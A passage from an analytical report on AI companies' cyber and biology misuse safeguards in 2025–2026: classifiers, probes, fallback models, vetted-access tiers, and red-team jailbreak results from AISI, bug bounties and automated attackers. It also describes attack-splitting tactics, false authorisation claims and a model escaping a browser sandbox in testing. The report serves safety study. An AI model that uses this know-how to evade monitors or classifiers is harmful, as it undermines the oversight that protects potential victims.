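Part of the gap exists because the Responsible Scaling Policy had no capability threshold for cyber. That omission became harder to defend as the models improved. When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 findings, it wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Anthropic also ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.5, released later that November, but its summary of conclusions had sections on autonomy and CBRN weapons and none on cyber. The conclusions for Opus 4.6 included a section on cyber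 risks, and the system card cited both of the 2025 cases in its discussion of the cyber tests.

### From detection to blocking

By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic no longer had useful tests of Claude's hacking ability. The model solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each, and completed 66% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark on the first attempt. It also did things that staff had expected only from later models. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported using Claude to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades.

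Anthropic responded with six cyber probes, which are checks on the model's internal activity that need little compute. Each was meant to track a different form of misuse. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company was rebuilding its enforcement process around these probes and "may" block traffic in real time. Fortune (2026) was more definite, listing the ability to block among the enforcement measures Anthropic was adding. The probes were fast enough to support blocking, but at launch Anthropic committed only to using them for detection and enforcement.

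Anthropic released two models in April 2026 with different cyber safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had stronger hacking abilities, only to vetted partners. Probes monitored three categories of cyber activity but blocked none of it because the users were trusted defenders, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Claude Opus 4.7 was available to everyone, and its safeguards automatically detected and blocked prohibited or high-risk requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Anthropic had also experimented with training Opus 4.7 to be less capable at cyber tasks, and it invited security professionals who needed the model for legitimate work to apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

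About eight months passed between the disclosure of the extortion case and the release of a general model with cyber blocking. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to test the safeguards it would need before releasing more capable models widely. It released one such model, Fable 5, widely that June.

Anthropic's support page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out the rules as of July 2026. The categories are much the same as those the company had used to monitor Mythos Preview.

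| Category | Examples | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus and Sonnet, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use, with almost no legitimate purpose | Computer worms, ransomware, mass data theft | Monitored | Blocked, even for approved users |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Monitored | Blocked unless Anthropic approves the user |
| Dual use, mostly benign | Finding vulnerabilities | Monitored | Not among the categories blocked |

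### Would blocking have helped?

The argument that Anthropic left cyber underprotected rests mostly on speed. Anthropic had designed its biological safeguards mainly against a novice who needs months of help, but an intruder can finish much sooner. In Anthropic's two worked examples from GTG-1002, breaking into a network took the model one to four hours and extracting data from a database took two to six. If those times are typical, an attacker could go from first scan to stolen data in three to ten hours. Anthropic had estimated that it could often fix a biological jailbreak in one to ten days, which would be too slow to help the victim of such a theft. The extortion case looks worse still, since the operator had potentially hit at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic banned the accounts.

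Anthropic could reply that its detection worked. It found both operations without a blocking classifier, and in the espionage case it used what it learned to warn the targets. Blocking requests alerts the attacker, who may move to another model before anyone has identified the targets. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own models, but it thought the misuse there probably reflected patterns across all the leading models.

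Blocking cyber requests can also hinder defenders. Security testers hired by a company scan its network, find weaknesses and show that an intruder could exploit them, which is also what a criminal does. The difference is whether the owner has given permission, and the code doesn't show that. GTG-1002's framework made the two harder to tell apart because each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic's biological classifiers withhold knowledge that few people have a good reason to want, but GTG-1002 needed very little secret knowledge and mainly needed a lot of routine technical work done quickly.

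Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 distinguishes between attacks that benefit from scale and attacks that depend on expert abilities, such as discovering highly novel vulnerabilities. The first kind can come from low-skilled groups or from elite groups running more operations at once. Both 2025 cases fit this first kind, so a classifier that looked only for exceptional hacking skill might have missed them.

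Later evidence shows that safeguards do burden defenders. The Google DeepMind probe discussed earlier wrongly flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding. On its July 2026 support page, Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. By October 2026, Anthropic let anyone look for vulnerabilities in their own source code but warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, both routine work for defenders. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes a similar restriction on a model released that July. Its classifiers allowed analysis of source code but not the search for vulnerabilities in binaries, the compiled form in which most software is sold. The rule makes some sense, because people usually have the source code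 of their own software, but it also shuts out researchers who have good reasons to check someone else's product.

The dual-use objection weakens as an attack proceeds. Scanning a network may be legitimate, but sorting a hospital's stolen records and writing a ransom demand is clearly malicious. Anthropic could have blocked requests of that kind in 2025 with little disruption to honest users, so concern for defenders does not explain why it didn't. But such a block would have come late, because an intruder who is ready to write a ransom note already has the data and can write the note himself. To protect the victim, a classifier has to act while the attacker is still trying to get in, which is also when it obstructs the most defenders.

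Anthropic later began blocking exploit development by default and exempting people it has vetted, which is a reasonable answer to this problem. An attacker posing as a security tester must then get past Anthropic's reviewers as well as the model. A state-sponsored group might manage that, or steal a vetted user's credentials. A lone extortionist would probably find it much harder, which suggests that the arrangement would have hindered GTG-2002 more than GTG-1002.

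How much more depends on facts that Anthropic has not published. It did not give the date of either attacker's first malicious request, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. It also did not say whether its classifiers had flagged any of the traffic before staff began to investigate. Blocking might have stopped some of the intrusions if the classifiers flagged the traffic early, but it would have come too late for the first victims if they flagged only the accumulated volume. Both cases are known because Anthropic caught them, so they do not indicate how many operations it missed.

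## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: wider coverage with a fallback model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted users, with some of the classifiers switched off.

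A year earlier, Anthropic had argued for narrow blocking, partly because people whose work is never blocked have little reason to look for a jailbreak. Fable 5's wider blocking gave many more people a reason to look for one. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The fallback model softens the effect of the blocking, since a blocked user may still get a useful answer.

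### Who gets Mythos 5

Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, and lifted the cyber classifiers for them. It planned a separate programme for selected biologists, who would work without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber ones still in place. Anthropic meant each user's exemption to match the work it had vetted them for.

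Classifiers run on the provider's servers, so they would not restrict someone who stole the model's weights. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic conceded that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. Anthropic did not believe that states were prioritising such attempts.

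### What the new classifiers block

The launch announcement listed three areas, and the system card added a fourth, the development of frontier AI models.

| Area | What Anthropic aimed to block in June 2026 | What it left open or offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive tasks, including many that defenders also perform | Opus 4.8, with some blocks lifted for users approved by the Cyber Verification Program |
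| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on either subject | Opus 4.8, and later Mythos 5 for vetted biologists |
| Distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) | Requests that appear to belong to such an effort | Opus 4.8 |
| Frontier AI development | A narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train large models | Most AI research, which the classifier should not affect |

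The older ASL-3 classifiers remained in place. Anthropic now described them as covering harmful chemical as well as biological use, and said it had deployed them with all its recent frontier models. In biology, Fable 5 therefore had both the older classifiers, which targeted help with weapons, and the new ones, which covered nearly the whole subject.

### Thresholds that did not require the classifiers

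By 2026 Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the 2025 CBRN-3 threshold, which concerned help for people with basic technical training, but CB-1 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one.

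Anthropic treated Mythos 5, like many earlier models, as having reached CB-1. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate. With only three teams of each kind, the comparison between generalists and specialists is also weak evidence.

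However, reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Nobody tested its biological designs in a laboratory.

Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own in 2025, but this time seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Those with the model rated its help as moderate. In separate sessions, expert chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, which was higher than the typical rating in biology. The model also made arithmetic errors that people had to catch, and its plans were not tested in practice. These results are a stronger reason to cover chemistry than Anthropic had for excluding it a year earlier.

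Anthropic used a different document for cyber misuse, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has two tiers of risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but added blocking classifiers anyway because the model's test results were so strong.

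Neither the broad biology classifiers nor the cyber ones followed from a crossed threshold. In 2025 the classifiers covered less than the threshold that triggered them, and in 2026 they covered more, which was the more cautious error. Because coverage doesn't track the thresholds, an outsider can't tell from the policy which hazards Anthropic will cover next or when it might withdraw coverage. In November the company judged that a successor, Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

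### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose someone using the Claude application asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A probe and a classifier check the conversation in the two stages described earlier. If they block the request, the application sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user which model handled it.

The API has no fallback by default. If a programmer sends the same request through it, the request fails, and the response gives a reason and a category for the refusal. The programmer can write code that tries another model, or can turn on an option that makes Anthropic's servers do so. On some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and nobody can turn it off.

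The API's default looks stricter, but its practical effect is small. A customer whose request fails can send it to Opus 4.8 directly.

### What Opus 4.8 can do with the request

After the fallback, two things limit the harm: Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own, and it is less capable than Fable 5.

How much less capable depends on the task. Anthropic tested both models with their safeguards off.

| Cyber test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
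|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced at the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 has almost none of Fable 5's ability to turn a Firefox crash into a working exploit, but it is nearly as good at reproducing a known vulnerability from a description. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore protects best against attacks that need expert exploit-writing. It protects much less against campaigns like GTG-1002's, described in the previous section, which relied mostly on standard tools and used Claude to work at scale. The group used a 2025 model, and Opus 4.8 is presumably better at the same work.

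Protection against such attacks depends almost entirely on Opus 4.8's own safeguards. To test several models' safeguards, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker tried to get each model to complete short cyber tasks, with up to 400 turns per attempt. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose tasks that models of about this level could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It also warned that some tasks were simple or had legitimate uses, so the 57% figure overstates the danger. Even so, requests that Fable 5 declines go to Opus 4.8, where the same attacker succeeded on more than half the tasks.

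paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, makes a similar point about a later version, Fable 5.1. According to this blogger's reading of the system card, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. If that is right, the classifiers did their job of keeping attackers away from the stronger model, and the weaker one was where the defences gave way.

Anthropic argues that falling back to Opus 4.8 gives criminals nothing new, because that model was already available and they could select it directly. The company concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8, and I see no flaw in that reasoning as long as the classifiers trigger in time.

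On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. Fable 5 handled the turns before each flag. On four other cyber tests, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked it and no fallback model took over, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers.

Biology is different because Opus 4.8 still has the ASL-3 classifiers, which should screen requests for help with a known weapon after the fallback. The fallback also removes access to the more advanced research ability that worried Anthropic in its CB-2 assessment. But Opus 4.8 still scored 0.47 on a test of practical virology questions, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.221 for human experts.

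### How the cyber classifiers held up before launch

Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Within a few hours, its staff developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single offensive questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it through a long task. AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It cautioned that the results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

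Other testers had less success. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equated to roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private bounty succeeded. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier attack and exploited one Firefox vulnerability, but found no universal jailbreak.

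The larger bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar classifiers, not Fable 5, which only the private bounty used, and they had no API access to automate their attacks. Anthropic listed both limitations but still described its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

### The restriction of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens and so suspended both models for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its classifiers were supposed to prevent.

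Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

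Anthropic's view has some merit. In July, its rules for Opus and Sonnet models did not block searching for vulnerabilities, and by September it allowed anyone to use Fable 5.1 to search source code for them. The use that prompted the restriction was therefore close to one that Anthropic permitted less than three months later. But the government had reason for concern even if that use was mild. Fable 5 was safe to sell only if the classifiers kept the public from accessing Mythos-level hacking ability, and someone outside the company had got past them almost at once.

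Because of a gap in one classifier's cyber coverage, everyone lost access to the model, including people who used it only for harmless tasks such as spreadsheets. Afterwards Anthropic called for a shared industry framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so that a narrow jailbreak would not have to prompt the same response as a universal one. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

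### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic first designed the safeguard for frontier AI development to work in secret. The original system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, stated that these measures "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt.

The company's stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers building equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers might ignore them. Secrecy also has a technical advantage, because users can see from a visible fallback that a classifier has fired, and an attacker can learn from that.

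This was a problem for everyone else, because a researcher who got a poor answer about machine learning could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had degraded the answer on purpose. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after what thezvi called "a massive negative reaction". Its changelog for 11 June records that these requests now fall back to an Opus model like the others.

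The reversal makes coverage easier for outsiders to measure. They can count visible fallbacks and complain about them, whereas hidden ones would have been very hard even to detect.

### False positives

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests was probably much lower. As an invented example, if every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance $p$ of being flagged, then

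$$1-(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0026$$

or about one request in 390. In reality the flags cluster. A lawyer might never see one, while a molecular biologist would have seen little else, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

Ordinary refusal tests don't measure this problem. On Anthropic's standard set of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran that test with model switching active, so a harmless request that was switched to Opus 4.8 and answered there would presumably not have counted as a refusal.

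Users noticed the downgrades. One reviewer found he could not ask Fable 5 about its own system card. paddo recounts that when the model returned in July, many people insisted it had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking group found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later made the effect easier to measure, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cyber misuse.

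The complaints are fair, but most of these people would otherwise have had only Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. A customer who fell back to Opus 4.8 in one session out of twenty was better off than one who had no access to Fable 5. This reasoning doesn't apply to biologists, who bore the burden of the broad classifier and got almost none of the benefit.

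On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in its own testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly reached Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. The company admitted that the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

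### Coverage from July to November 2026

Anthropic narrowed its blocking with each later release, mostly by letting more harmless work through.

| Model and date | Cyber coverage | Biology coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Offensive and dual-use tasks, including the search for vulnerabilities | Almost all requests |
| Fable 5, 7 August | No change announced | Dual-use research, with most everyday health and education questions allowed |
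| Fable 5.1, 1 September | As for Fable 5, except that anyone may search source code for vulnerabilities | The same safeguards as Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | High-risk tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits | Most research tasks |

Claude Opus 5, which came out in July between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, had lighter cyber classifiers. thezvi described it as weaker than the Mythos models at cyber offence and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, had cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Anthropic justified this by Sonnet 5's lower ability. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. It also found that the underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Attackers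 made such claims in both 2025 cases, so classifiers need to block more misuse when the underlying model is easier to persuade.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the most recent pair on 9 November, again one model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two areas made up nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cyber. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

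Access to Mythos 5.2, the less restricted model, widened at the same time. Organisations can apply for it through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Claude Enterprise customers can also use it without joining the cyber programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security limits what these customers can do with the model, but this control is looser than vetting even if the product is well designed, and a badly designed product would provide none.

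The fallback has become harder to maintain. In June Anthropic planned to send flagged requests to its most recent Opus model. By November flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, but flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This is probably because newer Opus models are too good at cyber tasks. In a test that asked models to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. A fallback protects only while it is clearly weaker than the model it replaces, so Anthropic must either keep using an older model for cyber requests or rely more heavily on a newer model's classifiers.

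## OpenAI's cyber safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built its strongest safeguards for biology and chemistry first, then for hacking. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. This was the first system OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, and it treated GPT-5 the same way in August. It added comparable cyber safeguards in February 2026 with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

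High and Critical are the two upper levels in the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated High in any area until safeguards are in place. Cyber is one of these areas, though it is not one in Anthropic's 2025 policy. OpenAI therefore had to add cyber safeguards once a model might have reached High, but the framework gave it little reason to add them sooner.

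### The biological safeguards

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could help a novice make or obtain a known biological or chemical weapon and use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes much the same attacker as Anthropic had in mind in 2025, a novice who needs repeated help and whom refusals and bans would slow down. But OpenAI's category also includes chemical weapons, which Anthropic's first classifiers did not cover.

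The monitor has two tiers. A fast topic classifier flags conversations that concern the subject. A slower model, called the safety reasoner, then compares the flagged text with a written taxonomy of threats to determine whether the user may see the answer. By July 2026 the monitor also blocked some laboratory help that has legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted life-science organisations can apply to have some of these restrictions relaxed.

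OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to give the two layers different weaknesses, so that a jailbreak that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first cyber monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as having High cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

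OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex qualified for a High cybersecurity rating. The model reached the company's minimum scores on three sets of tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for that rating. The clearest advance was in simulated network attacks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the longer, multi-stage scenarios in a set from the testing company Irregular. OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution. Fortune reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote without that qualification that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

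OpenAI reused the two-tier design from its biology safeguards. A topic classifier picked out cybersecurity content, and a safety reasoner sorted it using a new taxonomy. Educational and similar requests counted as low-risk dual use. High-risk dual use included complex exploits and large-scale scanning, and "harmful actions" included stealing data or credentials from someone else's system.

OpenAI was more lenient with cyber requests than with biological ones. It let any logged-in user use the model's advanced dual-use abilities by default and required identity verification only from people who used them frequently. OpenAI said the monitor could block unsafe prompts and answers, but the uses it listed were rerouting some high-risk traffic, collecting evidence about accounts and looking for advanced attackers. Rerouted requests went to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*,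 OpenAI's guide for developers. Anthropic adopted a similar fallback for Fable 5 four months later.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the safety reasoner caught 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky answers. Only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were actually risky, because OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. The topic classifier makes mistakes too, and OpenAI had set it to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. If it missed risky answers at that rate, the two tiers together would catch

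$$0.90 \times 0.888 \approx 0.80$$

or about four in five. The real figure may be higher, since a dangerous answer is probably easier to recognise as cybersecurity than an ordinary one.

OpenAI relied on enforcement to catch some of what the monitor let through. It tracked each account's risky activity over time and could warn the user, restrict access or ban the account. Companies that build products on the API could attach an identifier to each end user, so OpenAI could act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. The false alarms made enforcement less effective because staff had to review more harmless cases before they reached a real attacker.

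### What testers found before the February launch

Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the safety reasoner. They found six complete ones and fourteen that worked on most of the test questions. Other testers spent 2,151 hours checking whether it applied the taxonomy correctly, and found 132 cases where it failed to block something it should have. Britain's AISI then developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests when AISI could try each request up to 200 times.

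OpenAI took the hours spent as a sign that getting past the safety reasoner requires a lot of effort. The hired testers needed about 229 hours per complete jailbreak on average, but AISI needed only ten, so the average is a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker would take. OpenAI also noted that the better testing groups succeeded faster.

OpenAI launched the model anyway, partly because it expected to detect and ban anyone who jailbroke it. But flags from the safety reasoner also trigger the deeper review of an account, so a jailbreak that evades the reasoner may also hide the person using it. OpenAI had other ways of finding attackers, such as investigations based on threat intelligence, but the reasoner and account review were less independent than a list of safeguards suggests.

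OpenAI also acknowledged that an attacker might split a campaign into many low-risk steps, a problem it called under-studied. The group behind GTG-1002 had already done this with Claude in 2025.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people whose legitimate work would set off the monitor. Members who verified their identity could use the model for penetration testing, malware analysis and similar tasks. OpenAI still monitored them and could remove anyone who often asked for plainly harmful actions.

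The programme later offered more permissive versions of OpenAI's main models, GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber, as well as looser filters. OpenAI launched its wider security programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 with three levels of access, described in C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with safeguards adjusted for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, with stricter controls on the account. The Hacker News (2026) dates GPT-5.5-Cyber's release to June.

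According to its help page from that period, OpenAI barred approved organisations from using this access in products for their own customers because it had vetted only the organisations themselves.

### What GPT-5.6 added

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and treated all three as High in both cyber and biology. It added activation classifiers for the two larger models. These classifiers read the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probes do.

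When an activation classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The pause withholds text that an ordinary output classifier might block too late. OpenAI uses activation classifiers for higher-risk cases, and the older two-tier monitor still scans every conversation on all three models.

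By then one monitor design covered both domains, and OpenAI published results for each.

| GPT-5.6 test, July 2026 | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Risky cases the whole monitor caught | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Risky prompts it caught | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Risky answers it caught | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Acceptable responses from Sol without the monitor | 94.3% on severe requests, 91.1% on dual-use ones | 98.1% on production data, 99.8% on synthetic data |

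The monitor missed nearly four times as large a share of risky cases in cyber as in biology, while the model's own responses scored better in cyber. Each figure comes from a different set of test cases, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the lower cyber recall fits Google DeepMind researchers' finding that attack and defence closely resemble each other. OpenAI had also begun testing its biological safeguards against novel threats, which belong to the Critical level, and reported an early recall of 93.5% on the key prompts.

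OpenAI argues that missing one cyber request in five matters less than it seems, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Suppose an attacker needs five risky answers in a row and the monitor misses each one independently. The chance of getting all five at the first try would be

$$0.194^5 \approx 0.00027$$

or about one in 3,600. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, since whatever gets one request through is likely to get the next one through as well. OpenAI therefore concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks.

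OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for jailbreaks. The best one it found barely reduced the model's ability, since with blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further repairs it succeeded on none, though that result covers only this attack.

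AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber in every round of testing, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI had help that a real attacker would lack, including the safety reasoner's written reasoning and live classifier results. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

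Public users could still ask GPT-5.6 for help with debugging, security education and human-led vulnerability searches. The safeguards blocked the model from searching for vulnerabilities on its own at scale and from combining several exploits into one attack. OpenAI wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Some of the blocked activity was harmless, so the company let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

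OpenAI also widened the set of attackers it planned for. In February it had concentrated on sustained campaigns, which it distinguished from ordinary cybercrime such as opportunistic ransomware. By July its safeguards were also meant to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking many poorly defended targets. The extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 was much closer to this kind of attacker.

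### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August 2026 OpenAI split trusted access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber classifiers, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and perform better on some specialised tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on the leading models.

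OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each arrangement completes advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or building a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

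Removing the classifiers made almost no difference here because Sol's refusal training alone stopped nearly everything. Blue was more useful for everyday defensive work that the classifiers had been interrupting. Customers needed a model with different training for the most sensitive requests.

The classifiers may still have been necessary even though the gap between public and Blue access was small. A classifier is most valuable when someone has found a way past the model's refusals, and OpenAI did not describe the requests in this test as jailbreaks. A malicious Blue user with a working jailbreak would face one fewer barrier than a member of the public.

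### Astra and the Critical rating

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account.

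For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own refusals, after improving the classifiers for GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to beat earlier models. This partly accounts for Sol's low score, so the comparison may flatter Astra. But OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

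A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough without other safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

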